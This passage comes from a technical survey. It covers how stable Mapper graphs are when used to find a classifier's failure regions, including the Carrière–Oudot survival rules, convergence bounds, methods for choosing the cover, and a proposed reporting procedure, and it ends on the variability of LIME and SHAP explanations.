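Branches that hang down are found by sweeping a threshold upwards and keeping only the part of the graph below it. The tip of such a branch first appears as a separate piece, which joins the rest when the threshold reaches the junction, so the branch gets the coordinates (tip, junction). When two pieces join, the one that appeared later counts as the branch. This sweep misses branches that point up, and it finds the top of a loop but not the bottom. Extended persistence, which Carrière and Oudot use, adds a second sweep from the top down to find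 the upward branches and the bottoms of loops.

In the nine-input example, the Reeb graph has two arms that start at 0.10 and meet at 0.90. One arm counts as the trunk and the other as a branch, and both have the coordinates (0.10, 0.90). Suppose the test set also contains inputs along a side path that leaves the line where the probability of the true class is 0.57. The probability falls to 0.42 along this path, so the model misclassifies the inputs at the far end. The path adds a short branch with coordinates (0.42, 0.57).

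For comparison, the Reeb graph of a second model has no short branch, and its arms start at 0.10 and 0.15 and meet at 0.88.

| Feature | First model | Second model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.10, 0.88) | 0.02 |
| Long branch | (0.10, 0.90) | (0.15, 0.88) | 0.05 |
| Short branch | (0.42, 0.57) | none | 0.075 |

Only features of the same type can match, and the distance between two matched points is the larger of their two coordinate differences. An unmatched feature contributes half its length, because moving each end inward by that amount shrinks it to nothing. The bottleneck distance, here 0.075, is the largest of these values under the best possible matching.

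Because the distance is a maximum and not a sum, losing a hundred short branches of this length would change it no more than losing one. Carrière and Oudot also point out that the diagram only lists a graph's features, so two graphs with the same features in different arrangements have a bottleneck distance of zero. An auditor therefore can't use this distance to determine whether two failure regions are still adjacent or still contain the same inputs.

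### Which branches and loops survive a cover

If no point's filter value changes by more than 0.05, the persistence diagram of the Reeb graph moves by at most 0.05 in bottleneck distance. This standard result doesn't carry over directly to Mapper, because a small change can push a long feature past the end of an interval and delete it.

Carrière and Oudot work out when this happens. They assume a single continuous filter whose level sets change shape at only finitely many values, and a cover of open intervals in which no more than two overlap at any point. Given the diagram of the Reeb graph, one can then predict every feature of the Mapper graph:

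- Trunks always survive.
- For a branch that hangs down, take the lowest interval that contains its tip. The branch survives if its junction is above that interval and vanishes if the junction is inside it.
- For a branch that points up, take the highest interval that contains its tip. The branch survives if its junction is below that interval.
- A loop vanishes if it fits inside two neighbouring intervals put together.

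The rule for branches follows from the clustering step. If an interval contains the tip but not the junction, the branch is a separate piece and gets its own node. If the interval also contains the junction, the branch and the trunk form one piece and share a node.

The rule for loops explains why Belchí and colleagues lost the inner circle whenever an interval boundary fell on its centre. Two intervals together then contained the whole circle. Carrière and Oudot also study the MultiNerve Mapper, a variant that draws a separate edge for each connected piece of an overlap. With this variant, two half-circles that overlap at both ends get two edges, and a loop vanishes only if it fits inside a single interval.

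The cover in the worked example has three intervals, each 0.4 long, running from 0 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.6 to 1.0. The long branch survives because its tip, at 0.10, is only in the lowest interval and its junction, at 0.90, is far above that interval. The short branch vanishes because its tip, at 0.42, and its junction, at 0.57, are both in the middle interval, and the tip is in no lower one. The auditor may then miss the wrong answers at the end of the short branch, because they share a node with right answers from around the junction.

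Whether the short branch survives depends on where it lies. A branch of the same length running from 0.35 to 0.50 would survive, because its tip would be in the lowest interval and its junction above that interval. The original branch also appears if all three intervals of the cover shift up by 0.03, because the lowest one then ends at 0.43 and contains the tip at 0.42. The map then gains a failure region, although the data, the filter and the length of the intervals are unchanged.

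A branch longer than the longest interval survives wherever the intervals' endpoints fall. Carrière and Oudot say the same bound holds for all features of an ordinary Mapper graph, but by their own rule a loop in such a graph can be almost twice as long as an interval and still vanish.

An analyst would need intervals shorter than 0.15, the length of the short branch, to guarantee that the branch appears in the graph. With 25% overlap, this takes seven intervals over the observed range of 0.10 to 0.90. The theorem applies to a continuous space, where shorter intervals do no harm, but in a finite sample they contain fewer inputs and the clusters start to break up, as they did on the rolled sheet.

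### Each feature's margin of safety

The survival rules also give each feature a margin, which is the smallest change in filter values that could make it vanish. A branch's tip and junction may move independently, and the size of the change is the larger of the two movements. The long branch would vanish if its tip rose by 0.30, out of the lowest interval, while its junction fell by 0.20, into the middle one, so its margin is 0.30. A missing branch has a similar number, the smallest change that could make it appear.

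| Branch | Tip | Junction | In the Mapper graph | Change that could reverse this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.10 | 0.90 | yes | 0.30 |
| Short | 0.42 | 0.57 | no | 0.02 |
| Short, moved down | 0.35 | 0.50 | yes | 0.05 |

Carrière and Oudot prove that a feature survives any change of the filter smaller than its margin. A margin of 0.05 offers little protection when the filter is a predicted probability, because retraining the model can easily change the probability by that much.

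Even an arbitrarily small change in the filter can create a new branch, with its tip just below the end of an interval and its junction just above. A new loop has to reach past both ends of an overlap, so wide overlaps help to prevent it. Carrière and Oudot derive the rule of thumb that small overlaps capture more of the Reeb graph's features, while large ones keep new loops from appearing when the filter changes slightly.

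Calculating a margin requires the diagram of the Reeb graph, which an auditor doesn't have. The auditor has to estimate the diagram from the same finite sample used to build the Mapper graph, so the margin is also an estimate.

### How fast the graph approaches the Reeb graph

Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, study how the error shrinks as the sample grows. They assume that the data are independent draws from a smooth, bounded surface, which may have many dimensions. No part of the surface can be nearly empty: a ball of radius t around any of its points must have a probability of at least a·t^b, or 1 if that is smaller. The number b is roughly the dimension of the surface. The filter is continuous, the clustering is single linkage with threshold δ, and the intervals have equal length r and an overlap g of less than one half.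 (Carrière and colleagues call r the resolution, a word that elsewhere often means the number of intervals.)

Let ω(δ) be the most the filter can change between two points no further apart than δ. The bottleneck distance between the Mapper graph and the Reeb graph is then at most

r + 2ω(δ),

provided that three conditions hold:

1. The threshold δ is at most a quarter of the surface's reach, and at most a quarter of its convexity radius, a similar limit on distances within the surface. The reach is small if the surface bends sharply or comes close to touching itself, and a larger threshold could link parts that are really separate.
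2. Any two data points within δ of each other differ in filter value by less than the width of an overlap, gr. A link could otherwise jump across an overlap without leaving a shared point there, and the graph would lack an edge.
3. Every point of the surface has a data point within δ/4.

The nine inputs fail the second condition because neighbouring inputs differ by up to 0.25 in probability, while the overlaps are 0.1 wide. The inputs' Mapper graph still matched the Reeb graph, but the theorem did not guarantee this match.

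For many common filters, including the principal components and the length of the vector, the values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. With such filters, if a and b are known, Mapper's expected error in estimating the Reeb graph shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (log n / n)^(1/b), where n is the sample size. Carrière and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on (1/n)^(1/b) across all such problems, so Mapper's rate is the best possible apart from the logarithm.

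The best possible rate can still be very slow. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 2^b times as much data, which is four times as much for an ordinary surface, about a thousand times for ten dimensions and about a million times for twenty. Principal components add another error because the analyst has to estimate them from the sample, but this error shrinks like 1/√n, so it doesn't slow the overall rate when b is at least 2.

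### Setting the cover from the data

The same analysis leads to a rule for choosing the settings when a and b are unknown:

1. Fix the overlap at some value between one third and one half. Carrière and colleagues use 40% in their experiments.
2. Take a subset of about n/(log n)^(1+β) data points, where β is a small positive number. With β = 0.001, this is about 1,080 out of 10,000.
3. Set the linking threshold δ to the largest distance from any data point to the nearest point of the subset. In their experiments, Carrière and colleagues average this over 100 subsets.
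4. Find the largest difference in filter value between two data points within δ of each other, and divide it by the overlap. The interval length should be just above the result.

With nine inputs, the subset has four points. If these are 0, 2, 5 and 8, every other input is 1 away from the nearest of them, so δ = 1. The largest difference between neighbours is 0.25, and dividing by 0.4 gives an interval length just above 0.625. Two intervals are enough, for instance 0 to 0.63 and 0.37 to 1.0. The graph is then

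{0,1,2} – {2,3,4,5,6} – {6,7,8}

with error rates of 2/3, 0/5 and 2/3. It is coarser than the original path, but it has the same two failure regions and they contain all four errors. The rule satisfies the theorem's conditions only for large samples, and nine points are far too few. Even if the conditions did hold, the theorem would only promise an error of at most 0.63 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.13, which is more than the whole range of a probability.

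The usual alternative is to try many settings and keep those for which the graph seems stable. Carrière and colleagues object that this provides no statistical guarantee. Their rule provides one, but it relies on two maxima, so a single outlier can raise δ, and a single pair of close inputs with very different filter values lengthens every interval.

### Confidence regions

Carrière and colleagues give two ways to judge which features of a Mapper graph are real. The first follows from the theorem but is extremely cautious. When they tried it on a Klein bottle, a closed surface with known shape, the confidence regions were still very large with 10 million points.

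The second is the bootstrap, which draws n points from the data with replacement, rebuilds the Mapper graph, and measures its bottleneck distance from the original graph. Repeating this 100 times gives an estimate of the distance η that only 15% of the rebuilt graphs exceed. At a confidence level of 85%, any feature no longer than 2η may be an artefact. If η were 0.10, for example, the long branch (0.80) would count as significant and the short one (0.15) would not. The bootstrap that Sen and colleagues ran on the rolled sheet used less information, because it compared only the number of loops.

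In data on 145 people from a diabetes study, the settings rule produced a graph with two branches, matching two forms of the disease identified in earlier work. Both branches were significant. For 72 photographs of a toy duck taken from different angles, the rule produced a graph with a loop, but the loop was not significant. This loop is real, because the duck was photographed through a full turn, so a feature that fails the test may still be real, especially in a small sample.

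Carrière and colleagues used the bootstrap before anyone had proved it valid for Mapper, and they leave the proof as an open problem. Their 85% is therefore nominal. They also had to remove points from one noisy data set before building the graph, because Mapper is sensitive to outliers.

### A number for instability

Bottleneck distance takes no account of how many inputs a feature contains. Belchí and colleagues instead compare two Mapper graphs input by input. For each input, they list the clusters that contain it, one for every interval it falls in. The distance between two graphs with the same cover is the share of inputs whose lists differ:

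D = min (number of inputs with different lists) / n

The minimum is over all ways of pairing the clusters of one graph with those of the other within each interval, because cluster names are arbitrary. Instability is the average of D over pairs of independent samples of the same size. Two samples usually have no inputs in common, so each input also gets the clusters of the nearest input in the other sample.

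In practice there is usually only one data set, so Belchí and colleagues split it into k equal parts, leave out one part at a time, and build a graph from the rest. They then compare each pair of graphs on the inputs that both contain.

With the nine inputs and k = 9, each graph lacks one input. Removing input 2 puts inputs 1 and 3 in separate clusters in the middle interval, and removing input 4 puts inputs 3 and 5 in separate clusters in the top interval. Of the seven inputs that these two graphs share, only input 3 has a different list under the best pairing, so D = 1/7. But removing input 2 cuts off the failure region {0,1} from the inputs the model handles best, while removing input 4 splits the map down the middle. A small D therefore doesn't guarantee that the connections stay the same.

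On two noisy concentric circles, Belchí and colleagues found that instability jumped where the structure of the graph changed. As the linking distance increased, instability fell while stray fragments disappeared, then rose sharply at each later change, from when the inner circle first lost detail to when the two circles merged. When they varied the number of intervals and the overlap, they found ridges of high instability at the settings where the inner circle first appeared as a loop.

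Belchí and colleagues suggest looking for local minima of instability, but the lowest value isn't automatically the best. With few intervals, the inner circle appeared as a cluster without a hole, which is a simple and fairly stable result. They therefore recommend examining the whole range of settings. If a graph gains structure while instability hardly rises, the new structure is probably in the data.

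They also prove an upper bound on instability. Choose any distance γ, and let the "ideal" clusters be those that the algorithm would find if it knew the whole population. Instability is then at most twice the sum of three probabilities:

- that an input lies within γ of the boundary of an ideal cluster
- that the boundaries found from a sample differ from the ideal ones by more than γ
- that some interval contains no inputs.

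The first probability is large if a boundary cuts through a dense region. This is likely for failure regions that shade gradually into successes, because there is no gap for the boundary to follow. Low overlap between intervals also tends to raise this probability. Under further conditions on the clustering, a large enough sample makes the bound as small as one likes. Unlike Carrière and colleagues, Belchí and colleagues don't need a smooth surface, but they assume that the clustering problem has a single best solution in every interval.

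### Noisy samples and nested graphs

*Probabilistic Convergence and Stability of Random Mapper Graphs* (Brown, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2019) also does not assume a smooth surface, and it allows the data to lie near the underlying shape instead of exactly on it. It uses an "enhanced" Mapper graph, which keeps filter values along its edges. As the sample grows, the probability that this graph is within one interval length of the Reeb graph approaches 1. The distance used here is zero only if the two graphs have the same structure, so unlike bottleneck distance, it takes the layout into account.

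Once the cover is fixed, more data doesn't improve the guarantee. With intervals 0.4 long, the allowed error stays at 0.4 for any number of inputs, and the theorem doesn't give the sample size needed to reach it. Brown and colleagues also estimate how densely the data lie around each point and discard points in sparse areas, which could remove rare model errors from the map. They require that thickening the shape slightly doesn't change the number of pieces over any interval or overlap, and note that this condition often fails if the shape has a singular point, such as a sharp corner, at an interval's end.

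Another approach is to vary the settings continuously and record which features persist. This requires nested graphs, meaning that every cluster at one setting lies inside a cluster at the next. Dey, Mémoli and Wang developed a method like this, called Multiscale Mapper, for abstract spaces. But Bungula and Darcy (2024) point out in *Bi-Filtration and Stability of TDA Mapper for Point Cloud Data* that the Mapper graphs of actual data don't always nest.

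Whether the graphs nest depends partly on the clustering. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius and the minimum number of neighbours an input needs to count as part of a dense area. If the minimum is 1, DBSCAN is the same as single linkage. Increasing the radius or widening the intervals can then only enlarge or merge clusters, so the analyst can vary both together and keep the graphs nested. With a higher minimum, an input at the edge of two clusters can switch from one to the other as the radius grows, which breaks the nesting. Going from 11 intervals to 12 usually breaks it too, because the new intervals don't contain the old ones.

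For the nine inputs with their original cover, the graphs at linking distances 1, 2 and 6 are nested, and the two failure regions stay separate until the distance reaches 6. An auditor could report that whole range instead of a single graph. *Box Filtration* (2024) says that stable versions such as Multiscale Mapper are still hard to implement and that most users work with a single graph. Sen and colleagues prove a more limited result for GK-Mapper, their variant with a fuzzy cover. They can calculate how far one setting, which controls how fuzzy the cover is, can move before the graph may change.

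### Filters, embeddings and right-or-wrong labels

All the comparisons with a Reeb graph take the filter as given, so they can't show that it was a good choice. Even a Mapper graph that satisfies the strictest of these theorems can be useless in an audit. When position along the line was the filter for the nine inputs, the Mapper graph was a path of three nodes. This path has the same shape as the Reeb graph of position, which is a single trunk without branches, but it hid both failure regions.

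The assumptions about the data are also doubtful for a model's embeddings. Carrière and colleagues tested their method on geometric shapes, patient data and photographs, and there is no general reason for the embeddings of tweets or exam questions to form a smooth surface. Even if they did, the first and third conditions of the theorem together require every point on the surface to have a data point within one sixteenth of the surface's reach. About 50 evenly spaced points are enough for a circle of radius 1, but a ten-dimensional surface built from ten such circles would need more than 10^19. Real embeddings might vary in fewer than ten directions, but an auditor would need evidence that they do.

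The requirement of a continuous filter rules out the most obvious filter for an audit, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If even one input the model gets right lies within the linking distance of one it gets wrong, the filter values of two linked inputs differ by 1, so the overlap between intervals has to be wider than 1. Since the overlap is less than half an interval, the intervals must be longer than 2. One interval then contains every input, and Mapper reduces to ordinary clustering.

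The probability of the true class can also jump between nearly identical inputs, even when their predictions are nearly identical. If one input has the label "5" and the other "8", it could be 0.95 for the first and 0.05 for the second. With an overlap of 40%, intervals would then have to be longer than 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 under the rule of Carrière and colleagues, which again puts all inputs in one interval. Such pairs are most likely where classes meet or labels are wrong, and an auditor has good reason to look closely at both.

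Principal components and vector length avoid these jumps because they don't depend on the labels. The errors then appear only as colours on the finished graph. The theorems limit how far the graph's branches and loops can move, but they don't limit how much a node's error rate can change from one sample to the next.

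## How should the filter, cover and clustering be chosen?

Analysts usually choose Mapper's settings by computing a graph for every combination in a large grid, then picking the best one by inspection or by some arbitrary criterion (Oulhaj, Carrière and Michel, 2024, *Differentiable Mapper For Topological Optimization Of Data Representation*). The rule of Carrière and colleagues sets the interval length and linking distance from the data, but the analyst must choose the filter first. Several newer methods automate other parts of the choice.

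### Fitting the cover to the filter values

Ordinary Mapper gives every interval the same length, even if most inputs crowd into a small part of the filter's range. Alvarado, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *G-Mapper*, let the data decide where to cut:

1. Start with one interval that contains every filter value.
2. Apply the Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far the values in an interval depart from a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the result is below a chosen threshold, keep the interval.
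3. Otherwise, fit two bell curves to the values. If their means are m₁ and m₂ and their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, cut the interval at m₁ + (m₂ − m₁) × σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂), which is closer to the mean of the narrower curve.
4. Extend both halves past the cut, so that they overlap by a chosen fraction of m₂ − m₁. Go back to step 2 until no interval splits.

For points on a circle and a threshold of 10, the first interval scored 32.09 and split. Its left half scored 3.30 and its right half 10.64, so only the right half split again. The resulting three intervals gave a ring of four nodes, which correctly captures the circle's shape.

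The most relevant of the six tests used 10,000 images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, with each image described by 512 activations of ResNet-18. The filter was the norm of the activation vector. G-Mapper produced a cover with 33 intervals, while a graph tuned by hand had 70. Both graphs showed the same three pairs of related classes: cats and dogs, cars and trucks, and planes and birds. G-Mapper found its cover in half a second, while Multipass BIC, an earlier method that also splits intervals repeatedly, took 96 seconds.

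G-Mapper still depends on the analyst's judgement. Alvarado and colleagues counted a result as good if it resembled the hand-tuned graph, and they set the threshold separately for each data set, from 1.35 to 15. They also tried a cover in which every interval holds the same number of images. With G-Mapper's 33 intervals, this cover lost the link between planes and birds, so they switched to 29, which was still a choice made by eye.

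A threshold that works for one data set is also hard to reuse on another, because the test statistic grows with the sample size. For the nine probabilities in the worked example, the statistic is about 0.34, below the lowest threshold that Alvarado and colleagues used. G-Mapper would therefore keep a single interval, and with a linking distance of 1 all nine inputs would share a node. With ten copies of every input, the statistic would rise above 3 and G-Mapper would split the interval when using that lowest threshold, although the model's errors would follow the same pattern. Two runs on the same data can also differ, because G-Mapper may start fitting the bell curves from different values.

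The D-Mapper method in *A distribution-guided Mapper algorithm* (Tao and Ge, 2024) fits all the intervals at once. It fits a chosen number of bell curves to the filter values and turns each curve into an interval by cutting off a share α/2 of its area at each end. With α = 0.01, an interval spans the middle 99% of its curve. A smaller α gives longer intervals and more overlap.

To choose α, Tao and Ge try 50 values and keep the one with the highest score:

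score = ½ × (silhouette + 1)/2 + ½ × (significant features / all features)

The features are the trunks, branches and loops in the graph's persistence diagram, and a bootstrap is used to determine which are significant. The score includes its second half because the silhouette score alone can be higher for a broken graph, as it was on the rolled sheet. On two separate circles, ordinary Mapper had a silhouette score of 0.283 with 1% overlap, which broke one circle open, and only 0.246 with 10% overlap, which kept both circles whole. The combined score ranks the two graphs correctly, at 0.521 for 1% overlap and 0.812 for 10%.

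D-Mapper scored higher than ordinary Mapper on all three artificial shapes that Tao and Ge tried, but by small margins (0.858 to 0.820 in the best case). Half of the score is the share of a graph's features that are significant. In each comparison every feature of both graphs was significant, so D-Mapper's advantage came entirely from more compact clusters. The share also doesn't rise when a graph shows more detail. A plain path has only one feature, its trunk, so its share is perfect if the trunk passes the test. Tao and Ge acknowledge that this half of the score mainly measures stability and ignores how rich the graph is.

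D-Mapper poses a risk for audits because its intervals can miss inputs at the ends of the filter range. For the two separate circles, the chosen α was 0.127, so the lowest interval began above the bottom 6% of its curve. Inputs below that point are in no interval unless another one reaches them. If the filter is the probability of the true class, those inputs are the model's worst errors. An auditor who uses D-Mapper should count the uncovered inputs and, if there are any, extend the outermost intervals to the ends of the range.

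Ruscitti and McInnes (2024), in *Improving Mapper's Robustness by Varying Resolution According to Lens-Space Density*, raise a similar objection to equal intervals. When the density of filter values varies widely, small changes in resolution can greatly alter the graph, so they vary the resolution with the density.

### A safe range for one setting

GK-Mapper, which Sen and colleagues published in June 2026, has no filter and no intervals. It fits c fuzzy clusters directly to the data points and lets each cluster take the shape of an ellipsoid. If d_ij is the distance from input i to the centre of cluster j, measured in a way that follows the ellipsoid's shape, the input's degree of membership in that cluster is

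u_ij = 1 / Σₖ (d_ij / d_ik)^(2/(m − 1))

The fuzzifier m, which must be greater than 1, controls how evenly each input's membership is spread across the clusters. Each node corresponds to one cluster and contains the inputs whose membership in that cluster is at least t. Edges form as in ordinary Mapper.

The graph can change only when some membership crosses t, so Sen and colleagues calculate how far m can move without changing it. They divide each membership's distance from t by the fastest rate at which that membership changes near the current m. The smallest result is the safe radius. For example, if t is 0.30, a membership of 0.32 that changes by at most 0.5 per unit of m cannot reach t until m has moved by 0.04. To find the highest t at which the graph has any edges, they take each input's second-highest membership and pick the largest.

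On five data sets, the radius ranged from 0.0003 to 0.1596. The smallest value was for the handwritten digits, where m was 2.4, and it is too small for the guarantee to be of practical use. Raising m to 2.5 changed 11 edges in a graph that had 23. A rival method with spherical clusters showed no changes because its graph had no edges. Sen and colleagues warn against reading this as stability, but a program that only counted changes would have ranked the empty graph higher.

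Their strongest result is also less impressive than it looks. On 569 breast tissue samples, the same change in m altered 879 of the 1,734 edges in the rival's graph and 11 of the 21 in GK-Mapper's, so the number of changes was about half the number of edges in both cases. The change in m was only 0.10, which is within GK-Mapper's radius of 0.1596, so no edge should have changed. This may have happened because the fuzzy clustering settled on a different solution when it ran again. The theorem assumes that the clusters move smoothly with m, and Sen and colleagues don't prove that they always do.

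The radius applies only to m. The analyst still has to choose c and t, and c is a whole number, so it can't change by a small fraction.

### Learning the filter

Alvarado and colleagues take the filter as given, as do Tao and Ge, but Oulhaj and colleagues learn it from the data. An input normally enters or leaves an interval abruptly as the filter changes, so there is no useful gradient for learning the filter. Oulhaj and colleagues therefore let an input just outside an interval join it with a probability that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 with distance.

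The search then takes 200 steps. In each one, the program draws ten random assignments of inputs to intervals, builds a graph from each, and adds up the lengths of all the features in its persistence diagram. It then adjusts the filter slightly to increase the average total. In short, it looks for the filter that gives the graph the most pronounced structure. (*A Mapper Algorithm with implicit intervals and its optimization* (2024) develops the random assignment further. It draws two intervals for each input from a mixture of bell curves, so that no input ends up in none.)

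For points on the surface of a human figure, an octopus and a table, the search recovered almost exactly the directions a person would pick, such as height for the human. On the table it found the direction along the legs, which the first two principal components miss because they follow the broad top. A harder test used the activity of 26,270 genes in each of 1,529 cells from human embryos. Although the search never used the embryos' ages, the learned filter sorted the cells by age better than the initial filter, which weighted every gene equally.

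That agreement with age is good evidence for this data set. But the filter had 26,270 weights for 1,529 cells, and a linear filter with more weights than points can usually give the points any values, so the search could produce structure from noise. The same problem would arise with the most disputed tweets in the work of Rair and colleagues. Running the search on shuffled data would show how much structure it finds by chance.

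Pronounced structure may also be unrelated to the model's errors. Mathematically, the function that measures the graph's features doesn't have to be the filter. It could be the model's error, and the search would then be for the filter under which errors form the most pronounced peaks. Oulhaj and colleagues don't try this. Anyone who does should learn the filter on one half of the inputs and draw the map from the other, because the search would tend to find some concentrations of error by chance.

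G-Mapper, D-Mapper and the learned filter all leave the choice of clustering algorithm to the analyst. Madukpe and colleagues compared five clustering algorithms on two concentric circles, with 15 intervals and 20% overlap, and only DBSCAN showed two distinct circles. K-means did worst, but they had set it to find ten clusters in every interval, and a strip across two circles contains at most four arcs. They also compared four filters and favoured principal components, but concentric circles vary equally in every direction, so the data have no principal direction to find. Madukpe and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in higher dimensions.

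### Stable graphs, compact clusters and useful maps

The methods pursue different goals, and none of them is to find a model's errors.

| Method | What it sets | What it favours | What the analyst still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Mapper | Number and position of the intervals | Intervals with roughly normal filter values | Filter, test threshold, overlap, clustering |
| D-Mapper | Position and overlap of the intervals | Compact clusters and features that survive resampling | Filter, number of intervals, clustering |
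| GK-Mapper | Shape of the clusters | Clusters that fit elongated data | Number of clusters, t, range of m to search |
| Learned filter | Filter | Long branches and loops | Type of filter, resolution, overlap, clustering |

Other methods look for agreement between graphs. *Ensemble learning for mapper parameter optimization* (Fitzpatrick, Jurek-Loughrey and colleagues, 2023) searches for regions of the parameter space in which the graphs agree. Oulhaj and colleagues group this work with ensemble Mapper and object that such methods may combine graphs from completely different filters, with no guarantee for the result. According to Madukpe and colleagues' summary, Vannoni and colleagues (2024) combine a numerical measure of graph similarity with visual inspection in their work on brain data. *Topological Representations of Local Explanations* (2022) and *MOUNTAINEER* (2024) also tune for stability,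 and the first favours graphs with few separate pieces.

Stability alone tends to favour coarse graphs. We can see this with the nine inputs by setting the linking distance to 2, leaving out one input at a time, and comparing two covers, the original three intervals and a single interval that contains everything. With three intervals, the middle cluster splits in two whenever input 3 or input 5 is missing, and the instability measure of Belchí and colleagues, averaged over all pairs of the resulting graphs, is about 0.10. With a single interval, the remaining inputs always form one cluster, because no gap is wider than 2, and the instability is exactly 0.

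A program that minimized instability would so choose the single interval. That gives a one-node graph with an error rate of 4/9, the model's average, and no failure region. With three intervals, both failure regions survive all nine removals, each losing at most the removed input. All the instability comes from the middle cluster, where the model does better than average. An auditor should therefore measure the stability of the failure regions rather than that of the whole graph.

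Compactness can instead favour many small clusters, as in the broken circle. Sen and colleagues also found that stability, cluster quality and preservation of the data's shape often conflicted, and that no variant of Mapper did best on all three. A fourth criterion is usefulness for finding errors. An auditor could measure it by the share of all errors that fall in the failure regions and by how far those regions' error rates exceed the average, using inputs that were not used to choose the settings.

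### Running and reporting a sweep

No method chooses the filter, cover and clustering all together, so an auditor can vary them, disclose the settings tried, and report how each failure region changes. Steps 2, 3 and 6 below have precedents in published work. Steps 1, 4 and 5 are inferences from the results above, and the procedure as a whole is untested.

1. Fix the embedding and the filter before looking at the errors, and write down the reason. For example, an auditor who wants to find confident mistakes could filter by the model's highest predicted probability. Run a random projection alongside it for comparison.

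2. Declare a grid of settings. The grid that Belchí and colleagues used for their two circles had 420 combinations of resolution and overlap, and Brain Dynamics Lab's *Tutorial 4* shows users of its Mapper software how to test all combinations. For a few thousand inputs, an auditor might take 11, 12, 20, 21, 40 and 41 intervals, overlaps of 20%, 30% and 40%, and three linking distances, 54 settings in all. The neighbouring numbers are there because one extra interval can make a feature vanish. One of the linking distances could come from the rule of Carrière and colleagues.

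3. Fix the definition of a failure region, for instance a connected group of nodes that each have at least twice the average error rate, with at least ten different inputs in the group. Loughrey and colleagues used explicit rules of this kind in their search for groups of patients.

4. Name one setting as the reference before building any graphs, and list its failure regions. For each region, record the share of the other settings in which more than half of its inputs lie in a single failure region. Record separately how often they also make up more than half of that region, because otherwise a merger would count as a success.

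5. List the failure regions that appear under other settings but not under the reference. Loughrey and colleagues warn that an unstable graph may miss some of the regions they search for, and the reference graph may be the one that misses them.

6. Publish the result for every setting, including the number of inputs that the clustering discarded and any random seeds. This follows the advice of Belchí and colleagues to examine the whole range.

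The nine inputs show why step 4 needs both numbers. The reference setting is the original cover with a linking distance of 1, and the region {0,1} is tracked through four other settings. The minimum of ten inputs does not apply in this example.

| Other setting | More than half of {0,1} in one node | In one failure region | And more than half of that region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds of 0 to 1, no overlap | no | no | no |
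| Linking distance 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Linking distance 6 | yes | yes | no |
| One interval, linking distance 2 | yes | no | no |
| Share of settings | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Counting only whether the inputs stay together gives 75%, but that includes the graph with a single node, which would keep any set of inputs together. Requiring a failure region lowers the figure to 50%, and also excluding the merger with {7,8} lowers it to 25%.

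These shares depend on the grid. Adding ten more linking distances above 6 would push the first two close to 100% and the third close to zero, without providing any new information about the model. The auditor has to declare the grid in advance and publish the full table, so readers can see which settings keep a region intact and judge whether those settings are sensible.

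## Is a Mapper graph more stable than local explanations?

Local explanations, which explain single predictions, also depend on settings, and some of their scores change every time the program runs. No published study seems to put a Mapper graph and local explanations through the same test on the same model, so we can't yet say which is more stable. The closest work builds Mapper graphs out of local explanations and measures how much the graphs change when the explanations do.

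### How LIME and SHAP score features

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near one input by a simple one. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting random words from a text.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the predicted probabilities.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
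4. Fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the feature scores.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. In the explanation of one prediction, the highest-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A single local explanation can therefore expose a fault that affects many inputs, although it doesn't show which ones.

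SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a year later, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's score is the average change in the prediction when that feature becomes known, over all orders in which the features could become known. With M features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

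where the sum runs over all sets S of other features and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known.

Suppose a model uses income and debt to predict whether a borrower will default. Its average prediction, called the base value, is 0.20. Knowing only this borrower's income raises the prediction to 0.50, knowing only the debt raises it to 0.30, and knowing both raises it to 0.90. Income adds 0.30 if it is known first and 0.60 if it is known second, so its score is the average, 0.45. Debt adds 0.10 if it is known first and 0.40 if it is known second, so its score is 0.25. The base value and the two scores add up to the actual prediction, 0.90.

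Most models can't make a prediction with features missing, so SHAP fills them in with values from a background dataset. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, reaching 4,096 for 12 features and more than a million for 20. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, therefore usually evaluates only a sample of them and estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression. The weights favour combinations with nearly all features absent or nearly all present. With 12 features, a combination with one feature present gets 252 times the weight of one with six.

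### Why the scores vary

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because copies far from the original get little weight. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook, and *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because every call draws new copies. Kernel SHAP also draws its combinations at random. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable, but they still come from one arbitrary draw.

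SHAP's scores also depend on the background data. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the background average. If each year of age adds 0.01 to the predicted probability, the age of a 50-year-old scores +0.10 against a background with an average age of 40, and −0.10 against one with an average age of 60. Both scores are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the background would draw opposite conclusions from them.

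A small change in the input can change the scores as well. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near an input x for the input x′ that maximizes

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

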